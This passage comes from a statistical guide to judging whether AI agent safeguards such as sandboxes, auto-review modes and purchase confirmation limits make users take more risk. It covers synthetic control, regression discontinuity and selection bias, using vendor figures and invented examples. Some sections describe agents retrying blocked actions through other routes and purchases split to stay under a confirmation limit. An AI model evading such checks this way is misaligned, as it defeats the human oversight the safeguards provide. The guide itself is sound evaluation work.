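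Betts and colleagues also report that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure compares two sets of agents, so it does not estimate how any user's behaviour changed after the launch. A sandbox also removes stops by design.

### Treating the launch date as a threshold

Some analysts treat the launch date as a cut-off and compare only the days just before and after it, assuming that those days differ only in the safeguard. *Regression Discontinuity in Time* (Hausman and Rapson, 2018) explains several ways this can go wrong.

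Data from the first week after a launch is limited, so analysts often gain precision by adding data from months before and after the launch, when other things may have changed. A study comparing students just above and below an exam's pass mark can avoid this problem by adding more students near the mark. Behaviour can also depend on what happened the week before, so the effect in the first week may differ from the lasting effect, and a single estimate of the jump at launch can't describe both.

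Researchers can also check the exam study for manipulation, because an unusual number of students just above the pass mark suggests that someone adjusted their scores. This check doesn't work for a launch date, because time passes at the same rate even if users postpone risky tasks until the launch.

Suppose users hear about the sandbox two weeks early and make 4 fewer grants per 1,000 sessions in each of those weeks. The fitted trend then projects 68.5 grants in week 20 instead of 70, so the estimated jump rises from 6 to 7.5. Hausman and Rapson discuss leaving out the observations closest to the release date. This removes most of the distortion but makes the estimate depend more on the projected trend.

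Another solution is to start the "after" period when the company first announced the safeguard, as *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) recommends for policies known in advance. The paper also shows how to model an unrelated disruption that began before the launch, but this works only if the disruption and the launch are far enough apart. If a new model comes out in the same week as the safeguard, the regression will estimate their combined effect as a single jump.

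### Synthetic control

A comparison series can help account for events that affect everyone, such as holidays. The simplest version adds one series to the regression, ideally one with a similar level and trend before the launch, as *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026) describes. Often no single series is similar enough.

Synthetic control combines several. The analyst takes series that the safeguard did not affect and weights them so that their average matches the treated series before the launch. The same weighted average then serves as the counterfactual afterwards. In the standard version, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The analyst chooses the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

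Σ (treated series − Σ w × unaffected series)², added over all weeks before the launch

In this invented example, the figures are permission grants per 1,000 sessions, and the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25:

| | Week 16 | Week 17 | Week 18 | Week 19 | Week 20 (launch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product with the safeguard | 55 | 59 | 57 | 61 | 65 |
| Product A (weight 0.75) | 60 | 64 | 60 | 64 | 60 |
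| Product B (weight 0.25) | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Weighted average of A and B | 55 | 59 | 57 | 61 | 59 |

The weighted average matches the treated product exactly before the launch. In week 20, the average falls to 59 while the treated product rises to 65, so the estimated effect is 6. Comparing week 20 with week 19 would have given 4, because that comparison doesn't account for the fall that would have occurred without the safeguard.

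Four weeks are far too few for a real study because, with enough series to choose from, some combination will match them by chance and then diverge.

### Finding series that the safeguard did not affect

When every user of an agent product gets a safeguard, the analyst has to look elsewhere for comparison series, and all the obvious candidates have weaknesses.

| Candidate | Why it might match | How the safeguard or something else could contaminate it |
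|---|---|---|
| Another product from the same company | Similar customers and holidays | People who use both products carry their new habits across, or the other product gets its own update |
| An interface without the feature | The same users and often the same models | Users move risky tasks to the protected interface |
| A region without the feature | The same product and updates | Holidays and rules differ, and international teams share settings |
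| Action types that the safeguard does not cover | The same users in the same sessions | Users who feel safer take more risks with these actions too |

Suppose a company adds a sandbox to its terminal program but not to its web version, and the two have equal numbers of sessions. If users move tasks that lead to 3 permission grants per 1,000 sessions from the web to the terminal, the rate rises by 3 in the terminal and falls by 3 on the web. The analyst would estimate an effect of 6 grants per 1,000 sessions, even though users grant no more permissions in total.

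A rise in actions the safeguard doesn't cover is one of the clearest signs of risk compensation, so these actions are often the worst comparison series, even though they are the most tempting. If an analyst studying a file sandbox uses outgoing emails as the comparison, any general increase in risk-taking will cancel out. If file deletions and emails both rose by 10 percent, the sandbox would appear to have had no effect. The analyst should treat uncovered actions as an outcome and find another series to compare them with.

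*Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) proposes adding a second comparison group when the first is not convincing. For example, an analyst could measure how the gap between terminal and web users changed, then subtract the change in the same gap for a rival product that added no safeguard. This removes any general shift among terminal users, but few analysts will have a rival's logs.

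### Microsoft's estimate of developer output

Murphy-Hill and colleagues, whose study of how coding agents spread at Microsoft provided evidence on peer influence, also used a form of synthetic control to estimate how the agents affected engineers' output. They measured output by counting pull requests merged into a project within 28 days.

The treated group used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of January 5 to 11, 2026. The comparison group had created pull requests but never used either tool. Both groups included only engineers with at least two merged pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, and the researchers removed people with unusually high or low counts. They randomly divided the comparison group into ten smaller groups and calculated a daily average for each.

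They then used CausalImpact, a program that estimates how the comparison series predict the treated series before a launch and uses that relationship to project the treated series forward. The data covered 461 days before January 5 and 115 days from then to April 29. Adopters merged 24.0 percent more pull requests per day than projected (95 percent interval, 14.5 to 33.7 percent). The estimate was 29.4 percent in February and 20.0 percent in March and April, but the intervals overlapped so much that the drop could easily be chance.

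This design removes the effect of anything that changed output equally in both groups, such as a company holiday, but not the effect of events that affected only adopters, such as a deadline for a product many of them worked on. To look for such problems, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo date, October 6, 2025, when no rollout took place. The estimate was −1.1 percent, with an interval of −10.6 to 8.6 percent.

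The placebo result supports the method. If adopters had already been pulling steadily away from their colleagues in the autumn, or if the program tended to produce large gains where none existed, the placebo estimate should have been well above zero. But the interval includes a false gain of 8 percent, a third of the main estimate.

A placebo date in October also can't rule out a cause that began in January. Engineers may have tried an agent because they were starting a large coding project, which would have raised their output anyway. Similarly, engineers who moved to other work in the spring had less reason to try the tools. If many of them ended up in the comparison group, its output would have fallen, making the agents' benefit look larger than it was.

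The ten comparison groups do little to solve this. The researchers formed them at random, so the groups differ only by chance, and no weighting of them can reproduce a trend specific to adopters. Groups based on product or division would have differed more from one another.

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks only with that same engineer's other weeks. Engineers merged 15.0 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50.1 percent more when they used them on five or more days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this only as an association, because people may use agents more in weeks with easier tasks. Someone who is on leave for most of a week will also use the tools less and merge less.

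The study estimated how adopting an agent changed engineers' output. It involved no new safeguard and didn't measure risk, and an engineer who merges 24 percent more pull requests could be delegating riskier work, safer work or the same mix. An analyst could apply the method to permission grants or irreversible actions, but would need different comparison groups, because people who don't use an agent have no such records.

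### Placebo tests for a safeguard

One placebo date gives little idea of how often false jumps occur. An analyst with a long series can repeat the analysis for many earlier dates, using only data from before the real announcement, and compare the real jump with the results. With 19 placebo dates, for example, the real jump would be the largest by chance about 5 percent of the time if every date were equally likely to produce the largest. Analyses of nearby dates share much of the same data, so 19 of them provide less evidence than 19 independent trials would.

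The analyst can also pretend that each comparison series received the safeguard on the real launch date. A similar jump in several of them would suggest that something else happened that week, or that the safeguard affected them too. Unlike tests with earlier placebo dates, this test can detect some causes that begin at launch. It will miss any that affect only the treated product.

### A checklist for before-and-after claims

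Anyone judging a claim that users took more risk after a launch can ask:

- **What was the trend before the launch?** A comparison of two averages will attribute an existing rise to the safeguard.
- **How many weeks of data came before it?** With four, even a large jump may be noise.
- **When did users hear about the safeguard, and when did they get it?** Check the announcement date and the weekly share of sessions in which it was on.
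- **What else changed at about the same time?** Look for new models, prices, defaults, logging changes and holidays.
- **Would the measure have changed if users had behaved exactly as before?** Fewer permission prompts after a sandbox launch, for example, say nothing about users' caution.
- **Does the confidence interval allow for autocorrelation?** If the study doesn't mention it, the interval is probably too narrow.
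- **Could the safeguard have changed the comparison series?** Users may have moved tasks between products or carried habits across.
- **How wide were the placebo intervals?** A placebo estimate near zero is weak support if its interval includes an effect as large as the one claimed.
- **Did the analyst choose the outcome, dates and shape of the effect in advance?** If not, see whether the result survives reasonable alternatives.
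- **Is the outcome a measure of risk?** More sessions or more merged code may only mean that people are getting more done.

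## Comparing cases just above and below a threshold

Some safeguards apply only above a limit. A shopping agent might make small purchases on its own but ask the user to confirm any purchase of $50 or more. Even if every user gets this rule on the same day, an analyst can use a regression discontinuity design, comparing purchases just below the limit, such as $49, with those just above it, such as $51. These purchases are nearly alike, but only the more expensive ones require confirmation. If users' later behaviour changes abruptly at $50, the confirmation is the likely cause.

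Agents can have several rules of this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person when the cost exceeds a set budget or its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Cursor and the research system RTBAS ask only when the estimated risk passes a threshold.

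### Estimating the jump

Let x be the purchase amount and c the limit. The effect of the rule at the limit is:

Effect = average outcome just above c − average outcome just below c

Few purchases are very close to $50, so the analyst also has to use some that are further away. Suppose people who make larger purchases also delegate more irreversible tasks. In this invented example, the irreversible share of their later tasks rises by 0.04 percentage points per dollar and jumps by a further 0.30 points at $50. If purchases are evenly spread, the average for $50 to $60 is 0.70 points higher than the average for $40 to $50, which is more than twice the true jump.

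The usual solution is to fit a separate straight line on each side and measure the gap between them at the limit. One regression does both:

Outcome = a + τA + b(x − c) + dA(x − c) + error

A is 1 at or above the limit and 0 below it. The jump is τ, b is the slope below the limit, and d is the difference between the two slopes.

The bandwidth, h, is the greatest distance from the limit at which the analyst still uses a purchase. A wide bandwidth includes more purchases, but a straight line may fit them badly. A narrow one reduces the resulting bias but makes the estimate noisier. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, recommend choosing the bandwidth with a statistical procedure, such as one that minimises the expected squared error. Analysts often also give the nearest purchases the most weight, using 1 − |x − c| ÷ h.

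An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval computed with such a bandwidth may contain the true effect only about 80 percent of the time, because it does not account for the remaining bias. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend a "robust bias-corrected" interval, which subtracts an estimate of the bias and accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. The analyst should also check whether the result holds with a somewhat smaller bandwidth.

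### When crossing the limit only changes the chance of a prompt

Other rules can trigger a confirmation below the limit. For example, Cursor has protections that can require approval for file deletions and browser tools, even in a mode that would otherwise run them automatically. A standing permission might also remove some confirmations above the limit. When either happens, the design is "fuzzy", and the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of cases with a confirmation.

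Suppose that 10 percent of purchases just below $50 lead to a confirmation, compared with 85 percent just above. If the irreversible share of later tasks jumps by 0.30 points, the estimated effect of a confirmation is:

0.30 ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.40 points

This figure applies to purchases that trigger a confirmation only because they reach the limit. It relies on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a changed default, so it would be misleading if the agent also emailed the user a warning about every purchase of $50 or more.

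### The action at hand and later behaviour

An analyst can use the design to answer two questions. One is how a confirmation affects the purchase it applies to. If 98 percent of purchases go through just below $50 and 90 percent just above, the confirmation stops some of them. This direct effect of the safeguard belongs in the prediction of how much harm it should prevent.

The other question, and the only one that bears on risk compensation, is whether the confirmation changes what users delegate or check afterwards. A user who sees the agent ask before a purchase may conclude that it will always ask when something matters, and so delegate riskier tasks. The confirmation could also remind the user to be careful, which would have the opposite effect.

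Even the second comparison can miss most risk compensation. Someone who buys a $49 item may know that the agent would have asked for confirmation at $50. If the rule makes everyone feel equally safe, users on both sides of the threshold delegate riskier tasks and there is no jump between them. The comparison measures only the additional effect of seeing a confirmation, so a result of zero doesn't show that users ignored the new rule.

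### Building the later outcome

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is a useful model. It used 412 million Facebook comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one, with a warning to the user. The researchers, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, took each user's first comment within five percentage points of a threshold and followed the user for 7 to 28 days.

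Among users with no recent violations, a deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12 per user. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23. After 28 days, this reduction was still significant, but the accompanying fall in how much people commented was no longer significant. Hiding a comment had no significant effect.

An agent study could build its outcome in the same way:

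1. Find each user's first purchase between $40 and $60 after the launch.
2. List the tasks the user requests over the next seven days, leaving out that purchase and any retries of it.
3. Calculate the share of those tasks that call for an irreversible action.
4. Calculate the same share for the seven days before the purchase. A jump there would suggest that the users on the two sides already differed.

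The number of later confirmations would be a poor outcome measure, because users could reduce it by keeping purchases just under $50. The irreversible share can't be calculated for users who request nothing in the following week. If confirmations drive some users away, those who remain just above and just below the threshold may no longer be comparable, so the analyst should also test for a jump at the threshold in the share of users who stay active.

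Using only each user's first purchase prevents people with many purchases near the limit from dominating the result. But a user whose first purchase is $49 may buy something for $55 the next day and see a confirmation then. This makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the jump, so the study should report how often it happens. An analyst who uses every purchase has to account for correlation between purchases by the same user and for overlapping follow-up weeks.

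### Splitting purchases to stay below the limit

The comparison fails if users or agents can choose which side of the limit they fall on. Suppose, in another invented example, that after the launch the logs contain 900 purchases between $45 and $49.99 and only 300 between $50 and $54.99, each by a different user. If a purchase were equally likely to fall in either range, we would expect about 600 in each, with a standard deviation of about 17. The count below the limit is about 17 standard deviations higher than that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

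This calculation is a binomial test, which works best in a narrow range around the limit. Purchases may also become rarer as prices rise, even without manipulation. The density test that the economist Justin McCrary proposed in 2008 allows for this. It estimates the number of purchases per dollar on each side of the limit, and how that number changes with price, then checks whether the two curves meet there. In the example, flat curves would be at 180 and 60 purchases per dollar. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) uses a version, developed in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018), that doesn't require the analyst to sort purchases into price ranges first.

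Shops often charge $49.99, so the curves might not have met even before the launch. Suppose that over an equally long period before the launch, there were 700 purchases in the lower range and 500 in the upper one. The ratio of upper to lower has since fallen from 0.71 to 0.33, a change of 8.6 standard errors on a log scale. About 200 purchases, or 40 percent of those expected in the upper range, appear to have moved below the limit.

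This bunching is evidence that people or their agents responded to the rule, but it is less clear whether they took more risk. A user who picks a $48 item over a $52 one avoids the confirmation and spends less, while one who splits $52 into payments of $49 and $3 avoids it and spends the same amount. Both users avoid the safeguard rather than rely on it, so this is not risk compensation, although splitting can also reduce the safeguard's benefit.

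Bunching can also create a false effect on later behaviour. Suppose that 40 percent of users in both ranges are hasty, and that 5 percent of their later tasks are irreversible, compared with 2 percent for everyone else. Before the launch, the average share of irreversible tasks is 3.2 percent in both ranges. The 200 hasty users in the upper range then move their purchases below $50. The average becomes 3.6 percent below the limit and 2 percent above it, so confirmations appear to make people much more cautious, even though nobody has changed what they delegate later.

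The analyst can leave out the purchases closest to the limit, a check known as a "donut hole". This helps if people reduce purchases by only a few cents, but not if they reduce them by several dollars. To find purchases split into smaller payments, the analyst can add up the payments that came from the same user request and use the total as the score.

A hidden risk score is harder to manipulate than a price. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* notes that if people can influence their score only imprecisely, similar numbers of people still fall by chance just above and below the threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no sign of bunching in Facebook's scores.

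### Retries, round prices and unreliable scores

An agent that can't see its risk score can still end up below a risk limit by trying again. When Cursor's classifier blocks a call, the agent can try another approach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's instructions to its agent, which forbid seeking the same outcome through a workaround but allow a materially safer alternative. If an analyst keeps only the attempt that ran, many blocked actions will appear as cases just below the limit. The first attempt is the right one to use because it came before any block.

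The same purchase can also appear twice in the payment records. *New regulations affecting cards issued in France*, a support page from the payment company Checkout.com, explains that when a payment is declined for lack of authentication, the shop can resubmit it after the customer authenticates. The analyst should count both records as one purchase.

Goods on the two sides of a round price may also differ. Gift cards, for example, often cost exactly $50, while clothes may cost $49.99. Comparing the same prices before the launch helps, as does looking for similar jumps at $40 and $60, where no rule applies.

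Coarse scores cause a different problem. If a model rates risk from 1 to 10 and the agent asks at 7 or above, the closest comparison is between actions scored 6 and 7, which may be very different. Even with a million cases, the analyst has only ten distinct scores to fit lines through. Cattaneo and Titiunik suggest that it may be better to compare neighbouring scores directly, but this requires assuming that cases fell on one side or the other as if at random. Codex has an even coarser rule, which interrupts a turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews. Turns with two consecutive denials are a poor comparison for turns with three, because the agent's persistence affects which group a turn ends up in.

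The comparison must use the score that triggered the decision. In *DelegationBench* (2026), every model tested stopped to ask the user less often when acting with tools than when judging a proposed action. Asking a model to rate old actions could therefore put those actions on the wrong side of the threshold.

The scoring model can also change. Cursor's classifier currently uses Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Haiku as a fallback, and the two might rate the same action differently. If a product's logs contain numerical scores, the analyst should estimate the jump separately for each model version before averaging the results.

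Some rules combine scores, for instance by requiring confirmation when either the amount or the risk is too high. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the density test to such rules, so an analyst can look for bunching anywhere along the boundary.

### Comparing the jump before and after launch

Something else may already change at the limit. If a shop offers free delivery from $50, people who spend $51 may differ from those who spend $49, with or without a confirmation. The analyst can remove this difference by subtracting the earlier jump:

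Effect of the new rule = jump after the launch − jump before it

If the share of later tasks that were irreversible jumped by 0.10 points at $50 before the launch and by 0.30 points afterwards, the estimated effect is the difference, 0.20 points. Economists call this a difference-in-discontinuities design. It is less precise than a single comparison because both jumps are uncertain.

Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2024) set out the assumptions in *Difference-in-Discontinuities*. The most important here is that the difference caused by the older rule would have stayed the same without the newer one. If the two rules influence each other, the estimate applies only to cases above the threshold that are subject to the older rule. Their example is Italian municipalities, where a population threshold determined the mayor's pay and, later, which towns got looser budget rules.

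In their model, a town's population is the same in both periods, but purchase amounts vary and may come from different users. An agent study therefore has to assume that, without the launch, the mix of users just above the limit would have changed in the same way as the mix just below it. Bunching that appears only after the launch breaks this assumption, because subtracting the pre-launch difference does not remove it. The subtraction also cannot detect an increase in risk-taking that is equally large on both sides of the limit.

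### Evidence from payment limits

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply regression discontinuity to an agent's confirmation limit or to a payment limit. The closest research concerns contactless cards, which let customers pay small amounts without entering a PIN. *Consumer Adoption and Use of Payment Technology* (Brown, Felber and Meyer, 2025) uses debit card transactions to study how consumers reacted to a higher contactless limit. *It All Depends on the Intensity of Use* (Juri, 2024) summarises a Swiss National Bank study of raising the limit from 40 to 80 francs. Contactless payments rose significantly, but mainly among people who already paid that way.

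Contactless payments increase after the limit is raised partly because more purchases qualify, so the increase doesn't show that people became less careful with their cards. Fraud figures are also hard to interpret. The consumer organisation Which? notes that UK contactless fraud fell from 2.7p per £100 spent in 2019 to 1.8p in 2020, but attributes little of the change to the limit because the pandemic had transformed how people shopped.

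Comparing payments just above and below a limit would avoid much of that problem, though card rules make the comparison fuzzy. Vixio's *Regulatory Influencer* lists the European limits for skipping authentication as €50 per payment, a running total of €150 and five consecutive contactless payments, so even a €10 payment may require authentication. Running totals also make it harder to avoid authentication by splitting a large payment into small ones.

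### Cases far from the limit

A jump at $50 is evidence only about purchases of around $50. A user who approves a $51 purchase without reading the confirmation might read one for $5,000 carefully, and the most severe harms may come from purchases that large. The same problem affects thresholds based on risk scores, because deleting a live database may score far above the level at which the agent starts asking for confirmation.

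If some companies set the limit at $50 and others at $500, an analyst can estimate the jump at both, but the companies may differ in other ways. A company can also randomise confirmations for purchases between, for example, $30 and $100, while always asking above that range and never below it. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe this as a "tie-breaker" design. It covers more purchases and prevents users from avoiding a confirmation by lowering the price by a few dollars. It still provides no direct evidence on a $5,000 purchase. To get that evidence, the company would have to withhold some confirmations on the purchases where a mistake could lose the most money.

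## When users choose the safeguard themselves

Many safeguards are optional. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a keystroke lets a Claude Code user change who reviews the agent's actions. Users who turn a safeguard on may already have behaved differently from those who don't. Comparing the two groups then mixes that earlier difference with the safeguard's effect, a problem known as selection bias.

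### Who switches a safeguard on

The bias can go in either direction. Adopters may take fewer risks than other users from the start if they chose the safeguard out of caution, or more if they chose it because their work is dangerous.

An automated reviewer can attract both users who review actions manually and users who work without guardrails. Anthropic, for example, describes its auto mode as a middle ground between the two. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at Gusto who wanted the speed of skipping prompts without the risk, and another at Nuro who disliked clicking "approve" so much that he had started to build his own reviewer.

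The direction of the bias is hard to predict from people's attitudes or jobs. Wu and colleagues tested 80 pairings of a security worry with a safeguard and found no significant association in any. Developers on safety-critical systems approved agent actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

Vendors and employers also affect who can adopt a safeguard. Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview that supported only two models and was available to Team customers first, and administrators could disable it. Early adopters therefore differed from other users in plan, model and employer as well as habits.

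The same person may also choose differently from one session to the next. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31 percent of respondents said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. Comparing one person's sessions therefore doesn't remove selection, because the manual sessions may contain the most dangerous work. The Gusto engineer, for example, returns to manual review for production systems.

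### The gap between groups and the change within them

In this invented example, some users switch on an optional sandbox in June:

| Irreversible share of actions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 1.6% | 1.7% | +0.1 points |
| Other users | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Gap | 1.1 points | 1.2 points | +0.1 points |

An analyst who has only the later data will see that adopters' irreversible share is more than three times as high as everyone else's, and may blame the sandbox. But 1.1 of the 1.2 points were there before anyone had it:

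Gap after = effect on adopters + gap that would have existed anyway

Cautious adopters produce the opposite error. If the share of irreversible actions they delegated had risen from 0.2 to 0.5 percent while other users' share stayed at 0.5 percent, the later data would show no gap, even though the adopters' share had more than doubled.

Adopters may also respond more strongly than other people would. Someone who would let an agent run a database migration if its mistakes could be undone has a good reason to turn on checkpoints. Health economists call the equivalent pattern "selection on moral hazard", in which people choose insurance partly based on how much more care they will use once they have it. *Selection on moral hazard in the Swiss market for mandatory health insurance* (2022) reports that people whose use of care responds most to coverage were 25 to 35 percent more likely than average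 to choose the plans with the lowest deductible. An accurate estimate of how adopters respond may therefore be too high for a company that plans to turn the safeguard on for everyone.

### What vendors have compared

Four published figures compare people or agents with and without a safeguard. None of them measures whether anyone delegated riskier work.

| Figure | Who was compared | Adjustments described | What it can support |
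|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions | Flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use, May to June 2026 | None for user, task or session length | Within this sample, manual sessions contained such harm more often |
| Anthropic: about 25% more pull requests | Auto-mode users on Team and Enterprise plans, against a group Anthropic does not define | None | Auto-mode users produce more, for whatever reason |
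| Cursor: 40% fewer stops | Agents with and without the sandbox | None | Sandboxed agents interrupt people less |
| Vorwerck: nine times longer between interruptions | Claude Code in auto mode and under the previous default | None | Auto mode interrupts people less |

Anthropic's pull-request figure could arise even if auto mode had no effect on output. People who write more code see more permission prompts, so they have more reason to switch to auto mode. Suppose heavy users ship 30 pull requests a month and light users ship 10, in either mode. If heavy users make up half of auto-mode users and 30 percent of everyone else, the two groups average 20 and 16 pull requests. Auto-mode users would then ship 25 percent more, solely because heavy users were more likely to choose the mode.

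Cursor's report that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones is hard to interpret. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland do not say whether they counted stops per request or per hour, or how the two groups' work differed. Some of the unsandboxed agents may rarely stop because their users approve every command automatically. If so, the sandbox would prevent more than 40 percent of stops for someone who had been approving commands by hand. Cursor also ran the same benchmark tasks with and without the sandbox, which removes differences between users, but it used that test to measure how well the agent worked, not how often it stopped.

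Trębacz and colleagues counted interruptions under each mode for the same actions in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, described earlier, so they did not have to compare two groups of users. Selection may still have affected which actions were in the set. They also note that the ratios depend on the use case and configuration.

### The flagged-session comparison

Anthropic's figures on harm need the most care, because they appear to show directly that the safeguard works. A safety pipeline had flagged the sessions for review. A model then graded each one from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The 6.3 and 2.4 percent are the shares of sessions in which the harm scored at least 7 and the user had not explicitly requested it. Anthropic reports that manual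 sessions did worse at every severity level it tested, but gives neither the number of sessions nor confidence intervals.

The second grade makes the comparison a poor test of risk compensation because it excludes harm from actions the user requested. If a user feels safe enough to ask the agent to delete live records and the deletion turns out to be a mistake, the harm isn't counted, even though this is one of the main ways risk compensation would cause damage.

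Differences in the work done in each mode could explain much of the gap. Anthropic recommends reviewing Claude's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and harms of 7 or more tend to occur in production. Suppose that, in both modes, 12 percent of flagged sessions involving production contain serious harm, compared with 1 percent of other flagged sessions. If production work makes up 48 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 13 percent of the flagged auto-mode sessions, the overall rates are 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though neither mode is safer for the same work.

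"Manual" sessions may also have had less human review than the name implies. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Some harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that ran under a standing permission without anyone seeing them.

Studying only flagged sessions adds another bias, because the denominator depends on what the pipeline flags. In another invented example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm, and the pipeline catches all 24. It flags 381 sessions in total in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, because in auto mode it also picks up sessions where the reviewer blocked something. Serious harm then appears in 6.3 percent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of flagged auto-mode sessions, even though the true rate is 0.24 percent in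 both modes. Publishing the share of all sessions flagged in each mode would let readers check for this bias, provided that the pipeline was equally likely to catch a harmful session in both.

Restricting the data to accounts that opted in to sharing can distort the comparison further if careful users opt in at a different rate from others. Suppose half of manual users review closely and have serious harm in 2 percent of their flagged sessions, while the other half have it in 7 percent, for an average of 4.5 percent. If 20 percent of the careful users and 60 percent of the others share their data, the careful users supply a quarter of the sample, and the measured rate rises to 5.8 percent. The rate for auto mode might barely change, since its reviewer is equally strict with everyone. Careful users could instead be more likely to opt in, which would make the measured manual rate too low.

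If auto mode sessions run longer, each contains more actions that could go wrong, so a per-session comparison would understate how much safer each action is in auto mode.

Anthropic's test with paid testers is better evidence about the reviewer itself, because the testers and the reviewer judged the same dangerous commands. But it can't show what people choose to delegate once they rely on the reviewer. A perfectly randomised version of the flagged-session study couldn't show this on its own either, because harm would reflect both the actions the reviewer blocked and any change in users' behaviour.

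### Comparing adopters with themselves and with each other

The simplest remedy is to compare each adopter with their own earlier behaviour, which gives 0.1 points in the sandbox example instead of 1.2. This removes stable differences between people, which can be large. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the type of activity explained 2.1 percent. But the remaining 70 percent includes differences in how the same person treats different activities, so an adopter's earlier behaviour is a less reliable baseline if their work changes.

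Later adopters can show what would have happened to earlier adopters without the safeguard. Suppose the share among users who switched on the sandbox in September had risen from 1.5 to 1.6 percent between May and July, before they had it. The June adopters' rise of 0.1 points would then look like a trend among people who want a sandbox, and the estimated effect of the sandbox would be zero. A comparison with users who never adopt would have missed this trend, because their share stayed at 0.5 percent.

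Both methods fail if people switch the safeguard on because they are about to do something risky. Suppose one adopter in ten has a database migration to run, turns on the sandbox the same morning, and would have run the migration without it. The migration raises that person's irreversible share by 4 points, so the average for all adopters rises by 0.4 points. Comparing adopters with their own history wrongly attributes this rise to the sandbox. Comparing them with later adopters doesn't correct the error, because the later adopters' migrations won't start until September, when they adopt the sandbox too.

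If a disturbance first appears on the day of adoption, an event-study plot would still look convincing, with a flat line before adoption and a jump immediately afterwards. The method of Rambachan and Roth would not help much, because the disturbance leaves no trace before that day. The timing of adoption can also hide a real effect. People who adopt a sandbox just after an agent has destroyed something may be unusually careful for a few weeks, which would offset any tendency to relax.

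An analyst can look for dated plans, such as a migration ticket opened before the company announced the sandbox. Excluding all new projects is a worse solution. Some people may have started a migration only because the sandbox made it feel safe, and excluding those projects would discard evidence of risk compensation.

### Matching, invitations and bounds

Matching pairs each adopter with a similar user who did not adopt, using records from before adoption. Useful characteristics to match on include the irreversible share, the amount of agent use, the plan, the model, the employer and the usual permission mode. Matching can't account for anything missing from the logs, such as what a user plans to do next week.

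Matching on a single month can even create a false effect. Few non-adopters have an irreversible share as high as 1.6 percent, and many of those who do have had an unusual month. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.7, and the average and spread among non-adopters stay the same, non-adopters at 1.6 percent in May will fall back to about 1.27 percent in June. Compared with them, adopters at 1.7 percent in June appear to have responded by 0.43 points instead of 0.1. Matching on an average of several months reduces this error.

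Randomly inviting people to use the safeguard addresses both timing and hidden differences, for the same reasons as randomly changing the default. However, people may ignore the invitation. An invitation that raises use by 10 percentage points needs about 100 times as many users as a trial in which everyone complies, because only a tenth of the people invited use the safeguard as a result.

If none of these is possible, the analyst can calculate the range of effects consistent with the data. Without further assumptions, this range is usually too wide to help. If 40 percent of adopters delegate at least one irreversible task, the figure without the safeguard could have been anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the effect could be anything from −60 to +40 points. Records of planned work can narrow the range. Suppose adopters' irreversible share has risen by 0.4 points and, judging from tickets,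 2 to 6 percent of them had already planned a migration that would raise each of their shares by 4 points. Those migrations account for 0.08 to 0.24 points of the rise, so if nothing else changed, the safeguard's effect is between 0.16 and 0.32 points, before allowing for chance.

### How a car insurer's data separated the two

Jin and Vasserman faced the same problem when studying a US car insurer in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021). Their data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car that recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking for up to six months. They received a small discount for taking part and could earn another at renewal by driving well. Only about 10 to 20 percent completed the programme.

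Monitoring should make people more careful, whereas risk compensation makes them less so, but the calculation is the same. It had two steps:

1. Jin and Vasserman compared claims during the first six months, adjusting for the characteristics that the insurer uses to set prices. Monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers. The average driver made about 0.05 liability claims in six months.
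2. They then followed the same drivers after monitoring ended, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same periods. Monitored drivers' claims rose by 0.009, so their claims had been 0.009 lower while the device was recording.

Changed behaviour therefore accounted for 64 percent of the original gap (0.009 ÷ 0.014), and the other 0.005 came from safer drivers choosing to be monitored. The device recorded for only 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full six months would have reduced claims by about 30 percent. In the sandbox example, changed behaviour accounts for only 8 percent of the gap (0.1 ÷ 1.2).

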